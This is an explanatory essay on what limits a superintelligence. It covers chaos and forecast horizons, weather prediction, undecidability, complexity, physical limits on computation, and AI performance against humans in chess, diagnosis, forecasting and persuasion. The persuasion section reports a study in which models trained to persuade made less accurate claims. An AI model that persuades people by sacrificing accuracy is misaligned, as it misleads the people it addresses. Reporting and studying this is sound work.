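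Memory accounts for part of the improvement. Astra scored 99.9 per cent when the software running the test preserved its earlier reasoning, and 62.7 per cent when it could keep only its own notes. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI had tripled an earlier model's score in July by changing two settings, one of which let the model keep its reasoning. Some of the low scores in March may therefore have come from forgetting rather than poor inference.

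All of these players start with prior knowledge. People bring years of experience with objects and games, and language models have trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The tests measure how much a player learns from a few new examples on top of that knowledge, which is very different from Yudkowsky's webcam example, where the system starts without it.

Unless they are lucky, all players also need a minimum number of actions to learn the rules of an unfamiliar game. *ARC-AGI-3* compares the best first attempts with the fewest actions needed by someone who already knows the rules, and attributes the difference to exploration. A better player can explore more cleverly, but still has to press a button to learn what it does if the opening screen doesn't show it.

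## What would stay out of reach of any intelligence?

No real mind could foresee the whole future, even if it knew every law of nature. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in the universe. Nothing would be uncertain to it, he wrote, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Such foresight is impossible partly because of the way errors grow, and partly because of limits set by mathematics and physics.

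### How quickly errors grow

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in each equal period of time. The length of time for which anyone can forecast it is roughly:

T ≈ (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)

- T is the forecast horizon, after which the forecast is too inaccurate to use.
- δ (delta) is the error in the initial measurement.
- Δ (capital delta) is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate.
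- λ (lambda) is the rate at which errors grow. An error becomes about 2.7 times as large in a time of 1/λ.
- ln is the natural logarithm, which rises very slowly. It is 6.9 for a thousand and only 13.8 for a million.

Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely therefore adds only about 6.9/λ to the horizon, however good the measurement was before.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a ball bouncing between three round discs on a flat board without friction. Two possible paths that start very close together strike a disc at slightly different angles, because the disc is curved, and spread apart afterwards. If the discs have a radius R of 2 cm and are L = 5 cm apart, the gap between the paths grows by a factor of at least 2L/R, or 5, with each bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown to 2.4 cm. That is more than the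 radius of a disc, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next one.

In the formula, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. A player who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Measuring it a thousand times more precisely extends this to seven or eight, and another thousandfold improvement, to the size of an atom, extends it to twelve.

Heninger is wrong to think that nobody could, even in principle, know the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle says that the more precisely an object's position is fixed, the less certain its velocity becomes, but this effect is much weaker for heavy objects. For an 80-gram steel ball, the principle allows errors as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. Vibrating atoms in the discs would spoil the prediction long before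 it reached that limit. The mistake makes little difference to Heninger's conclusion, because a ten-million-fold improvement in precision would add only ten bounces to the prediction.

### Chaos in the brain

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos to argue against the assumption that a superintelligence could do almost anything. A task can leave little room to outperform people, either because people already do it almost perfectly or because no intelligence could do it well. The paper puts most long-range predictions of chaotic systems in the second group.

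A superintelligence could often predict averages. For example, July in Paris will probably be warmer than January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. In some chaotic systems, however, the averages also change unpredictably.

In AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), Heninger and Johnson say they think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict. They cite evidence that single nerve cells and small networks of them can behave chaotically. For example, when a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, nerve cells in the retina respond to every flash in the same way. Above nine flashes a second, the response repeats only every second flash, and above twelve, every fourth. Above fifteen, the response becomes chaotic.

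The evidence about whole brains is less clear. Researchers disagree about whether normal electrical activity, recorded through the scalp, is chaotic or merely noisy. But activity during an epileptic seizure is clearly chaotic, and uncertainty about it doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At that rate, measuring a brain a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by three to five seconds.

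AI Impacts concludes that nobody could completely predict or control a human brain. That is probably right about the exact pattern of nerve signals, but much less follows about behaviour. A neighbour who catches the 8.15 train every weekday will probably catch it tomorrow, and we can predict this without knowing what individual nerve cells will do. Chaos in a cell affects behaviour only if larger parts of the brain amplify it instead of averaging it out, and AI Impacts found it hard to establish how often this happens. It also accepts that people can predict some behaviour long in advance.

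### Small advantages and steering

An agent can benefit from predictions only slightly better than other people's. Someone with a 51 per cent chance of winning each even bet will be ahead after 10,000 bets about 98 per cent of the time. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen gives an example from chess in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. By their 2016 ratings, the program Komodo should have scored about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. If that is its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. A small advantage grows in this way only when the agent can repeat the bet or game, so it helps less with a single decision.

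The forum post *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that if common, unpredictable chaotic systems made planning impossible, humans could not plan either. This is a good reply to the claim that chaos rules out superintelligence, but Heninger and Johnson claim only that even the best possible performance on some tasks is low. The post's question about how much regularity in the world remains undiscovered is more useful. Chaos theory does not answer it, and according to the post, there is no reason to assume that little is left.

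An agent can also steer a system it cannot forecast. Suppose a machine measures the pinball's position to a tenth of a millimetre after each bounce and nudges the ball back on course. The error grows to about half a millimetre before the next correction, so the machine can keep the ball between the discs indefinitely. Similarly, Heninger says good human players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps where its path is predictable, which mostly keeps it out of the chaotic part of the table.

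As AI Impacts points out, steering a system requires acting on the same things that disturb it, before the errors have grown too large. Nobody can steer a hurricane at present, but people need only a few days' forecast to leave its path.

### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Meteorologists have long thought that day-to-day weather forecasts cannot be useful beyond about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an error would grow about sevenfold in two weeks.

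If errors always doubled every five days, measuring the weather a thousand times more precisely would add 50 days to the forecast. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in 1969 that the real gain could be much smaller, because in his model the smallest errors double fastest. An error in the position of a single gust spreads to a thundercloud within hours, while an error in the position of a large storm takes days to spread across a continent. If the first improvement in measurement added five days to the forecast and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed ten days, however precise the measurements became. This limit is the original "butterfly effect", and it is stricter than the one given by the formula with a constant λ.

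Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, tested the idea with a detailed forecasting model. They ran the model repeatedly from starting conditions that differed by only a tenth of the usual measurement error. In one case, the runs gave drastically different forecasts for the fifteenth day. One run predicted extreme cold across most of the United States and slightly warm weather in northern Europe, where it was in fact very cold. The practical limit of forecasting was then about ten days, up from seven some 30 years earlier. Zhang and colleagues concluded that reducing measurement errors tenfold would add at most five days.

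Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model. They repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions for forecasts of 2020 weather until the model reproduced what had actually happened. With the best starting conditions, errors after ten days fell by 86 per cent, and the forecasts had some skill for up to 33 days.

Vonich and Hakim needed to know the outcome to find the starting conditions, so their result does not mean that anyone can forecast the weather a month ahead. Some of the adjustments also corrected faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into a different AI model, errors fell by at most 21 per cent.

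Another problem with using AI models to test the limit is that they lack the butterfly effect, as Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. The models learn from records that leave out the smallest and fastest movements of the air, so tiny errors grow much more slowly in them than they should. The models can even run backwards and "predict" the weather of six days earlier, which should be practically impossible.

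Leaving out detail seems to improve the forecasts. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared versions of the Pangu-Weather model that use time steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps behaved more like the real atmosphere, but its forecasts were useful for only two days. Their explanation is that a model can learn how small movements affect large weather systems on average without tracking each movement, and so avoids the errors that tracking introduces.

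### An extra day of warning

AI has improved hurricane forecasts without breaking any of these limits. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model whose three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. At the previous rate of progress, that improvement would have taken about ten years. The model learned from global weather records and almost 5,000 past storms. It makes a 15-day forecast in less than a minute, so forecasters can look at 1,000 possible futures for each storm.

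In October 2026, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head for south-eastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). The model also indicated a week in advance that a storm could form, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). A single storm is weak evidence, but this result is consistent with the average improvement.

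The forecasters do not know why the model is so accurate. Researchers had thought that predicting a storm's strength required very fine detail, yet this model uses a grid of squares 28 kilometres wide. Evidently, the best earlier methods could be improved by at least a day, even though experts had studied the subject with supercomputers for decades. A day is small compared with the two-week limit, but can be enough to evacuate a city. The Straits Times also quotes a senior US forecaster who says that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next, so human specialists still decide which to trust.

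### Questions that no program can answer

Some limits would remain even if every measurement were perfect. The best-known example, proved by Alan Turing, is that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop. Suppose that a program A could correctly predict whether any program stops. We could then write a program B that runs A on B's own code and does the opposite of what A predicts. B would run for ever if A predicted that it would stop, and stop if A predicted that it would run for ever. A would be wrong in either case, so no such program can exist.

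Computer scientists call a problem undecidable if no program can give the right answer in every case. Faster hardware doesn't help, because proofs that a problem is undecidable don't depend on how fast the program runs.

Kurt Gödel had found a related limit in mathematics in 1931. His first incompleteness theorem says that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer could check, leaves some true statements about whole numbers unproved. Turing's result helps to explain why. If a set of axioms correctly settled whether each program stops, a computer could find the answer for any program by listing all possible proofs until it reached the right one. Turing showed that no computer can do this for every program. Gödel's second theorem says that such a set of axioms cannot prove its own consistency. A superintelligence could add new axioms, but the theorems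 would still apply to the larger set.

These theorems rule out a method that works in every case, but particular cases can still be solved. Consider a program that searches for whole numbers that would disprove Fermat's last theorem and stops if it finds any. We know from Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem, published in 1995, that the program will never stop. A superintelligence might settle far more cases like this than people can, but we can't tell from the theorems how many.

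Self-reference also limits prediction. If a machine must answer yes or no to whether its next answer will be "no", either answer will be wrong, though an outsider could easily predict which one it will give. *Can scientists know that they do not know?* (2014) describes a broader argument by David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute. He concluded that any universe containing scientists who observe and predict it must contain questions they cannot answer, even without chaos or quantum effects.

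The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann used computability to argue against the possibility of superintelligence. He placed human-level intelligence at a certain level in a ranking of unsolvable problems by difficulty. Some problems at that level grow harder faster than any program can keep up with, so he argued that even exponential growth in computing power would not take machines beyond it. The argument's weakness is that it compares minds by the kinds of problem they could solve in principle and ignores how quickly they could solve them. A beginner who knows the rules of chess and a chess computer would both play perfectly with enough time, but only the computer can beat a grandmaster under normal time limits.

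### Problems that take too long

Many problems are solvable in principle but take too long in practice. A travelling salesman could find the shortest route through a set of cities by comparing every possible route, but the number of routes grows from 181,440 with 10 cities to about 6 × 10¹⁶ with 20.

This problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, such as a completed sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. "Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast methods, but nobody has proved it.

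Extra speed helps little when the number of steps a method takes grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, adding one to n doubles the work. A computer a million times faster can handle an n only 20 larger in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If the old computer could manage n = 50, the new one could manage n = 70.

Some critics conclude that AI can never be vastly better than people at real tasks. Gwern sets out their argument in steps:

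1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse.
2. Any agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) expected machines to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He thought their intelligence might not keep growing exponentially after that, partly because of computational complexity.

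### Gwern's replies

Gwern thinks all five steps are doubtful or false. NP-hardness concerns methods that find the exact best answer in every case, including the worst, and an agent rarely needs that. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was less than 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible one, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company.

Typical cases of hard computational problems are often much easier than the worst cases. Programs have found the exact shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, although comparing every route would take impossibly long. Engineers routinely use similar programs to check software.

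An agent can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow lines painted on the floor. Breaking good encryption may be impossibly slow, but documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency often avoided this by intercepting equipment, stealing keys and exploiting faulty software.

Gwern replies to the last two steps that diminishing returns can still have large consequences. A human has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, and each extra neuron probably added less than the one before. But humans have been to the Moon, and the survival of many other species now depends on what people do.

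Walsh grants that much of complexity theory concerns worst cases, but points out that approximation has limits too. Consider a puzzle with many switches and many conditions, where each condition is satisfied if any one of three particular switches is in the right position. Setting every switch at random satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that no fast method can guarantee noticeably more than that for every solvable puzzle, unless NP-hard problems have fast methods. This is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the puzzles people care about are equally hard.

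Gwern's replies defeat the general argument, which fails if any one of its steps is false. They do not show that a superintelligence would be vastly better at any particular task, and finding out whether it would be requires studying that task.

### Proved limits and believed ones

A widely accepted limit may turn out to be wrong. Around 1960 the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov suggested that the school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers, which takes about n² steps, was essentially the best possible. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a faster method within a week.

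Mathematicians then found better methods, and in 2019 they reached about n log n steps. Log n is roughly the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1, or about 20 for a million. Most experts thought nobody could improve on this. In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply whole numbers in very slightly fewer steps.

The same algorithms improved on n log n for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its separate frequencies. In November OpenAI proved that the number of steps in the fastest possible method grows as about n√(log n) in one standard model of computation, where each step multiplies two numbers by constants and adds the results. For a signal with a million measurements, n log n is 20 million and n√(log n) is about 4.5 million. These formulas leave out constant factors, so the new method may not be faster on a real computer.

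The November result is now a proved limit, but only for machines that fit the model. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (Hossenfelder, 2010) argues that in physics, too, a proof is no better than its assumptions, and nobody can be certain that those assumptions describe the real world. The paper distinguishes this kind of limit from things that are possible in theory but not in practice, and from things that people have failed to do so far.

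Weather forecasting has also passed a supposed limit. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, an earlier estimate held that learning to forecast from past weather alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. Current AI models do it with about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search for a past day almost identical to today, whereas the models learn general patterns. A superintelligence could probably find ways around more limits that assume a particular method, but it could not find a program that does what Turing proved impossible.

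### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to any fundamental limit, but little reason to think that the limits are far above it. Physicists can estimate how far away the limits are, at least for raw computation.

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy a computer must release as heat when it erases one bit of information:

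E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. Erasure sets the memory to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1, which leaves fewer possible states. The second law of thermodynamics allows this only if the surroundings become more disordered, so the memory has to give off heat.

At body temperature, 310 kelvins, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, enough to erase 6.7 × 10²¹ bits a second at that minimum. Its nerve cells send each other perhaps 10¹⁵ signals a second. If each signal erased one bit, the brain would be using nearly seven million times the minimum energy. If each erased a hundred bits, it would still be using 67,000 times the minimum.

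Computers also use far more energy than the minimum. A recent AI chip that uses 1,000 watts can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second, at 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules each. Even if every calculation had to erase 1,000 bits, the chip would use about 170,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase them at room temperature.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle avoid erasing anything by running its intermediate steps backwards after copying the answer. Such a machine could use less energy than Landauer's formula gives, though it would need more steps or more memory.

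### The most that a kilogram could compute

Energy also limits speed, because a physical system with a given amount of energy can change from one distinct state to another only so many times a second. Seth Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used this in 2000 to calculate the most that one kilogram of matter could compute:

operations per second = 2E/(πħ) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰

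E is the energy contained in the kilogram, which is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by Einstein's formula E = mc², and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The resulting rate is more than 10³⁵ times that of the brain or the chip. Reaching it would require converting the whole kilogram into energy at hundreds of millions of degrees and controlling the result, which nobody knows how to do. Lloyd's figure is therefore only an upper limit, but a machine a billion billion times slower would still be more than 10¹⁷ times as fast as the chip.

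Even Lloyd's computer would make slow progress with a method that takes 2ⁿ steps. The table shows the largest problem that each could finish.

| Who or what does the work | Steps per second | Largest n in one second | Largest n in the age of the universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with pencil and paper | 1 | 0 | 58 |
| A recent AI chip | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 50 | 109 |
| Lloyd's one-kilogram limit | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 168 | 227 |

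With n = 300, Lloyd's computer would not finish in the age of the universe. If someone found a method that took n² steps instead, it would need only 90,000 steps, which an ordinary phone could do in a fraction of a second.

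## In which tasks does skill above the human level matter most?

A computer running at the limit that physics allows would still only draw with an attentive child at noughts and crosses, because that game has no headroom. For any task, we can write the headroom as a subtraction:

headroom = the best human's error − the error that nobody could avoid

A task can have a high error rate even when greater skill wouldn't help. Someone who guesses how a fair coin will land is wrong half the time, but nobody could do better.

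Some people could get better at guessing the tosses of a bent coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Many players guess heads in about 70 per cent of rounds, as if they could tell which rounds will be tails. They are wrong in 42 per cent of rounds (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). A player who always guesses heads is wrong in 30 per cent, which is the minimum. The first kind of player can therefore reduce their error rate by at most 12 percentage points.

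We can set a lower limit on the headroom without knowing how much error is unavoidable. If a system makes fewer errors than the best people do with the same evidence, the people's extra errors were avoidable, so the headroom is at least as large as the difference.

A machine can also be useful where people make no errors. AI Impacts (2022) points out that people already choose lunch from a menu or write down a phone number about as well as possible, though something else might do these tasks faster or more cheaply.

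### An 800-point gap in chess

Chess has a great deal of headroom, and players have a good scale for measuring skill at it. If player A has an Elo rating of Ra and player B has one of Rb, A can expect this share of the points:

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. Players with equal ratings each expect half the game points. A player rated 400 below the opponent expects 1/11 of the game points, or about 9 per cent. A player rated 800 below expects 1/101, or about 1 per cent, which is equivalent to one win or two draws in a hundred games.

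The highest chess rating any human has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. The eight grandmasters in the international chess federation's report *Alireza Firouzja wins Quantbox Chennai Grand Masters 2026* (2026) had ratings between 2666 and 2766. Lists of chess programs rate the strongest at around 3,600. At face value, the strongest programs are between 700 and 950 points above these players.

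But the two sets of ratings come from separate pools of players. The programs on those lists hardly ever play rated humans, so little connects their scale to the human one. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 500 points to every program's rating would not change its predictions for games between programs.

An Elo gap also doesn't show how far either player is from perfect play. If the best humans played 99 per cent as well as possible and the best programs 99.9 per cent, the programs might still win almost every game.

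### Starting without a rook

A handicap measures more directly what the extra skill is worth. The open-source program Leela Chess Zero has versions that start with one or more pieces missing. Its developers estimate that if removing a particular pawn counts as 1, removing a knight counts as about 3, a rook about 4 and a queen about 8.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which the program started without a rook. Its human opponents had an average rating of 2166, the level of a strong club player, and each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela moved quickly and played up to 12 games at once. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 71 per cent of the points. Under the Elo formula, that score implies a rating about 155 points above the opposition's, so Leela without a rook performed like a human rated about 2320.

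Much stronger players have lost to it in fast games. Kaufman gives the results of three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. The table also includes several other matches. In blitz, players have a few minutes for the whole game, and in bullet about one.

| What Leela gave up | Opponent | Speed | Score (Leela–human) |
|---|---|---|---|
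| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | Blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet | Drawn |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly blitz | 44.5–14.5 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | Blitz | 14–20 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | Classical | 3–4, with one game left |

Xiong won a prize. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at that handicap and the slower speed, and only Xiong finished ahead of Leela.

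Human players do much better against Leela when they have more time. Playing without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of about 2900 in blitz but only about 2320 in the long games in Jerusalem. Its developers think that at classical speed, it would be evenly matched without a rook against a player rated about 2400, and without a knight against a strong grandmaster rated about 2600, which would make its extra skill over the grandmaster worth roughly a knight.

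A perfect player with an extra rook would presumably never lose, so Leela's wins depend on human mistakes. Grandmaster Sadler says that in these games, playing the best moves matters much less than keeping the position tense, and Leela often gives up still more material to keep it tense. In Jerusalem, beating Leela from a rook ahead took an accuracy score of at least 97 per cent, as measured by another chess program, and some players who scored 92 lost.

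These results give a lower limit on the headroom in chess, since nobody knows how much better than Leela a perfect player would be. They also show that a head start can make up for a large difference in skill, if the side with the head start is competent and has time to think.

### Diagnosing illness

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science*. In this system, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who ask for information, order tests and challenge one another's conclusions before settling on a diagnosis. The study used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 more typical ones from an emergency department. In each simulated case, the doctor or system started with a short description of the patient and had to ask for everything else.

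The system was right on 83.2 per cent of the hard cases. General physicians were right on 36.1 per cent when they could consult reference works and 22 per cent when they could not, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). On the emergency cases, the system scored 80.3 per cent and the physicians scored 46.8 per cent.

The physicians' error rate on the hard cases was 63.9 per cent and the system's was 16.8 per cent, so at least 47 percentage points of the physicians' error was avoidable. On the emergency cases, the figure is about 33 points.

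This is room for improvement over a generalist working alone, which is less impressive than room for improvement over the best humans. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or whole teams usually handle such hard cases, and none took part. The journal also prints cases that somebody eventually solved. In an ordinary clinic, many patients recover or leave before anyone finds the answer, so more of the error there may be unavoidable.

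Most of the system's advantage came from the language model inside it. GPT-5 with a short, plain prompt got 78.9 per cent of the hard cases right, and the panel added only about four points. The panel also cut the estimated cost of tests by about $3,000 a case, from $8,400. On the emergency cases, the newer GPT-5.5 scored around 85 per cent with or without the panel. Microsoft attributes this to gains shrinking near the theoretical maximum, according to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*. That may be right, but nobody has measured the maximum. The scores could also match because the same gap in the model's medical knowledge limits both setups.

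The gap was smaller in a test on real records. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model the notes of emergency patients, limited to what the doctors had known at the time. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was right or nearly right in 67 per cent of cases and physicians in 55 per cent. The two studies are hard to compare because this model was older than Microsoft's and the scoring was different. The model saw only text. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) that it would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

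Some of what looks like poor diagnosis is due to missing evidence. Google's AMIE, a chatbot, questioned 98 patients in writing before they saw a doctor. According to Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026), the final diagnosis was first on its list in 56 per cent of cases and among the first seven in 90 per cent. AMIE had no full medical record and could not examine anyone. A more intelligent system could rank the possible diagnoses better, but it still could not feel for a swollen gland. Physicians wrote more practical and cheaper treatment plans than AMIE did.

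Final diagnosis is the easiest part of diagnostic work to score, but those scores may overstate the ability of AI models. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a test of 21 language models on 29 standard cases. All of them reached the right final answer more than 90 per cent of the time, but they were poor at listing the possible explanations, which a doctor needs early on, when deciding about tests.

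The health benefits of better diagnosis depend on the treatment available. Finding a curable infection a day sooner can save a life, but correctly diagnosing an incurable disease may change very little.

### Forecasting world events

Forecasters give probabilities, so a simple count of right and wrong answers won't do. The usual measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event's real chance, given all the available evidence, is p and someone forecasts q, their average score will be:

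p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the error that nobody could avoid, and the second is the headroom. Suppose the real chance of a ceasefire is 70 per cent and a forecaster says 60. The unavoidable error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the headroom is 0.1² = 0.01. A perfect forecaster would improve the score only from 0.22 to 0.21, but the ten-point error could matter a great deal to an aid agency deciding whether to send a convoy.

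Some people forecast events much better than others. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters, the best performers in forecasting tournaments, could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In a simple chaotic system, better measurement adds a fixed number of days to a forecast. The superforecasters' skill instead multiplied the range by five, which suggests that ordinary forecasters' methods limited them more than chaos did.

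AI has caught up with superforecasters very recently. The benchmark ForecastBench scores forecasts on dataset questions, about things like economic statistics, and market questions, taken from websites where people bet on or predict events. In April 2026 superforecasters had a Brier score (lower is better) of about 0.039 on market questions and the best AI about 0.059, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters overall, and one, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions. The institute, which runs the benchmark, last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on today's questions.

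Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that some of the market questions, such as whether July would be the warmest on record, are really about data. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, makes a more damaging criticism in *The Copier Line*. Forecasters on market questions see the current market price, and none of the 527 that ForecastBench had tested by August reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, but a forecaster could do that well mostly by copying the price.

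Copying is less of a worry in live tournaments, because everyone can do it. In September AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on world events. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the companies involved, attributes these results to the amount of research the systems can do. A model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. He thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but that people often rely on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long.

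### How much better could forecasts get?

A system that equals the best people at a task may have little room to surpass them. The computer scientist Daniel Reeves and his colleagues found in 2010 that betting markets predicted sports results only about 3 per cent more accurately than a simple statistical model, and film takings about 6 per cent more accurately. The remaining error may be due to luck. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sport is a special case, because leagues work hard to keep matches even and a contest with a predictable winner would have no audience. On Metaculus, where most questions are about politics and world affairs, professional forecasters improve on a guess of 50 per cent by about three times as much as the markets did in sport.

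The essay then guesses how good a forecaster could become. Its example is an event that will happen, but to which a good prediction market gives a 50 per cent chance. If the best possible AI improved on people by as much as markets improved on simple models, it would give the event a 54 per cent chance on average. If its advantage were like that of the best chess programs over top players, which the essay puts at about three pawns, it would give 62 per cent. The essay admits that these figures are rough, and there is no strong reason to expect similar room for improvement in chess and politics. Still, they are a useful reason to doubt that a superhuman AI would simply know what will happen.

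Even a few percentage points can be worth a lot over many bets. Hindustan Times reports that one developer of an AI forecasting system turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But that was the sixth-best return in the market's history, and people who lose their stakes get less publicity. A rival company's $100,000 portfolio grew by 6 per cent between June and September.

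Governments would benefit most from conditional forecasts, which compare what will happen if they adopt a policy with what will happen if they don't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that AI did significantly worse on such questions about a year earlier. Researchers believe AI is still behind the superforecasters on them but haven't yet measured by how much.

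### Changing people's minds

Skill at persuasion has no known upper limit. In one of the largest randomised experiments on persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025 by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 language models tried to change the opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues.

Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and instructing it to use a particular technique did so by up to 27 per cent. Making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual mattered less. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Some of the gain may therefore have come from making claims less accurate than an honest campaigner would accept, and a human willing to do the same might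 also become more persuasive.

The experiment mostly compared models and methods with one another, so it can't show how far a model could exceed a gifted human speaker. It also tested people who had agreed to take part in a conversation, whereas voters in an election hear from both sides and can stop listening.

### Why experts are good at some things

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), by the AI researcher Kaj Sotala, reviews psychologists' work on why people become skilled at chess but not at, say, predicting share prices. According to this research, experts learn patterns that help them see what matters in a situation and what is likely to happen next. To learn these patterns, they need a subject with stable regularities and quick, clear feedback on their mistakes.

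Weather forecasters do well because they make the same kind of prediction every day and soon find out whether it rained. Mathematicians, accountants and livestock judges also do well. Stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts do badly, even after years of practice. An intelligence analyst may face a different problem every time and never learn whether the answer was right.

Experts can perform poorly at a task for two reasons. The subject may have no regularities that anyone could use, as with a fair coin, in which case greater intelligence would not help. Or it may have regularities but give individuals too little feedback to find them, in which case a superintelligence may be able to do much better. A parole officer learns what happened to a few hundred prisoners in a career, often years later. A system with the records of a million prisoners could find patterns that no officer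 has the chance to see.

Intelligence analysis seems at least partly similar to the parole officer's work. Superforecasters, most of whom knew little about the countries concerned, made more accurate predictions than professional analysts who had access to classified information. Most professionals had not learned to use the regularities that were there.

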